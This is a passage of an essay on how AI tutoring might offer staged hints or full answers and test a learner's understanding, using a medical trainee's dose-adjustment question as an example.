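Adults should be able to choose between getting the answer and getting help to work it out, and to switch easily during a conversation. A service could offer help in stages, starting with a question, then a hint, then a single worked step, with the full answer always available. It is harder to leave this choice to pupils, because many will choose the answer if they can and may not notice that they learn less. A school therefore has good reason to make hints the default for homework, but much less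 reason to do so when a pupil is only curious about volcanoes.

A user who asks for an explanation may still not understand it, and a long one may only make her more confident, as it did the readers in Steyvers's experiments. Trying a new case is a better test. After explaining why the dose should be halved, the model could ask the trainee what she would do if the patient's kidneys recovered to three quarters of their normal rate, and wait for her answer before replying. A wrong answer would show her a gap that she might never have found by rereading the explanation. But if the model's explanation was itself mistaken, she could pass this test by repeating the mistake, so she should still check the facts it relies on in a drug reference.
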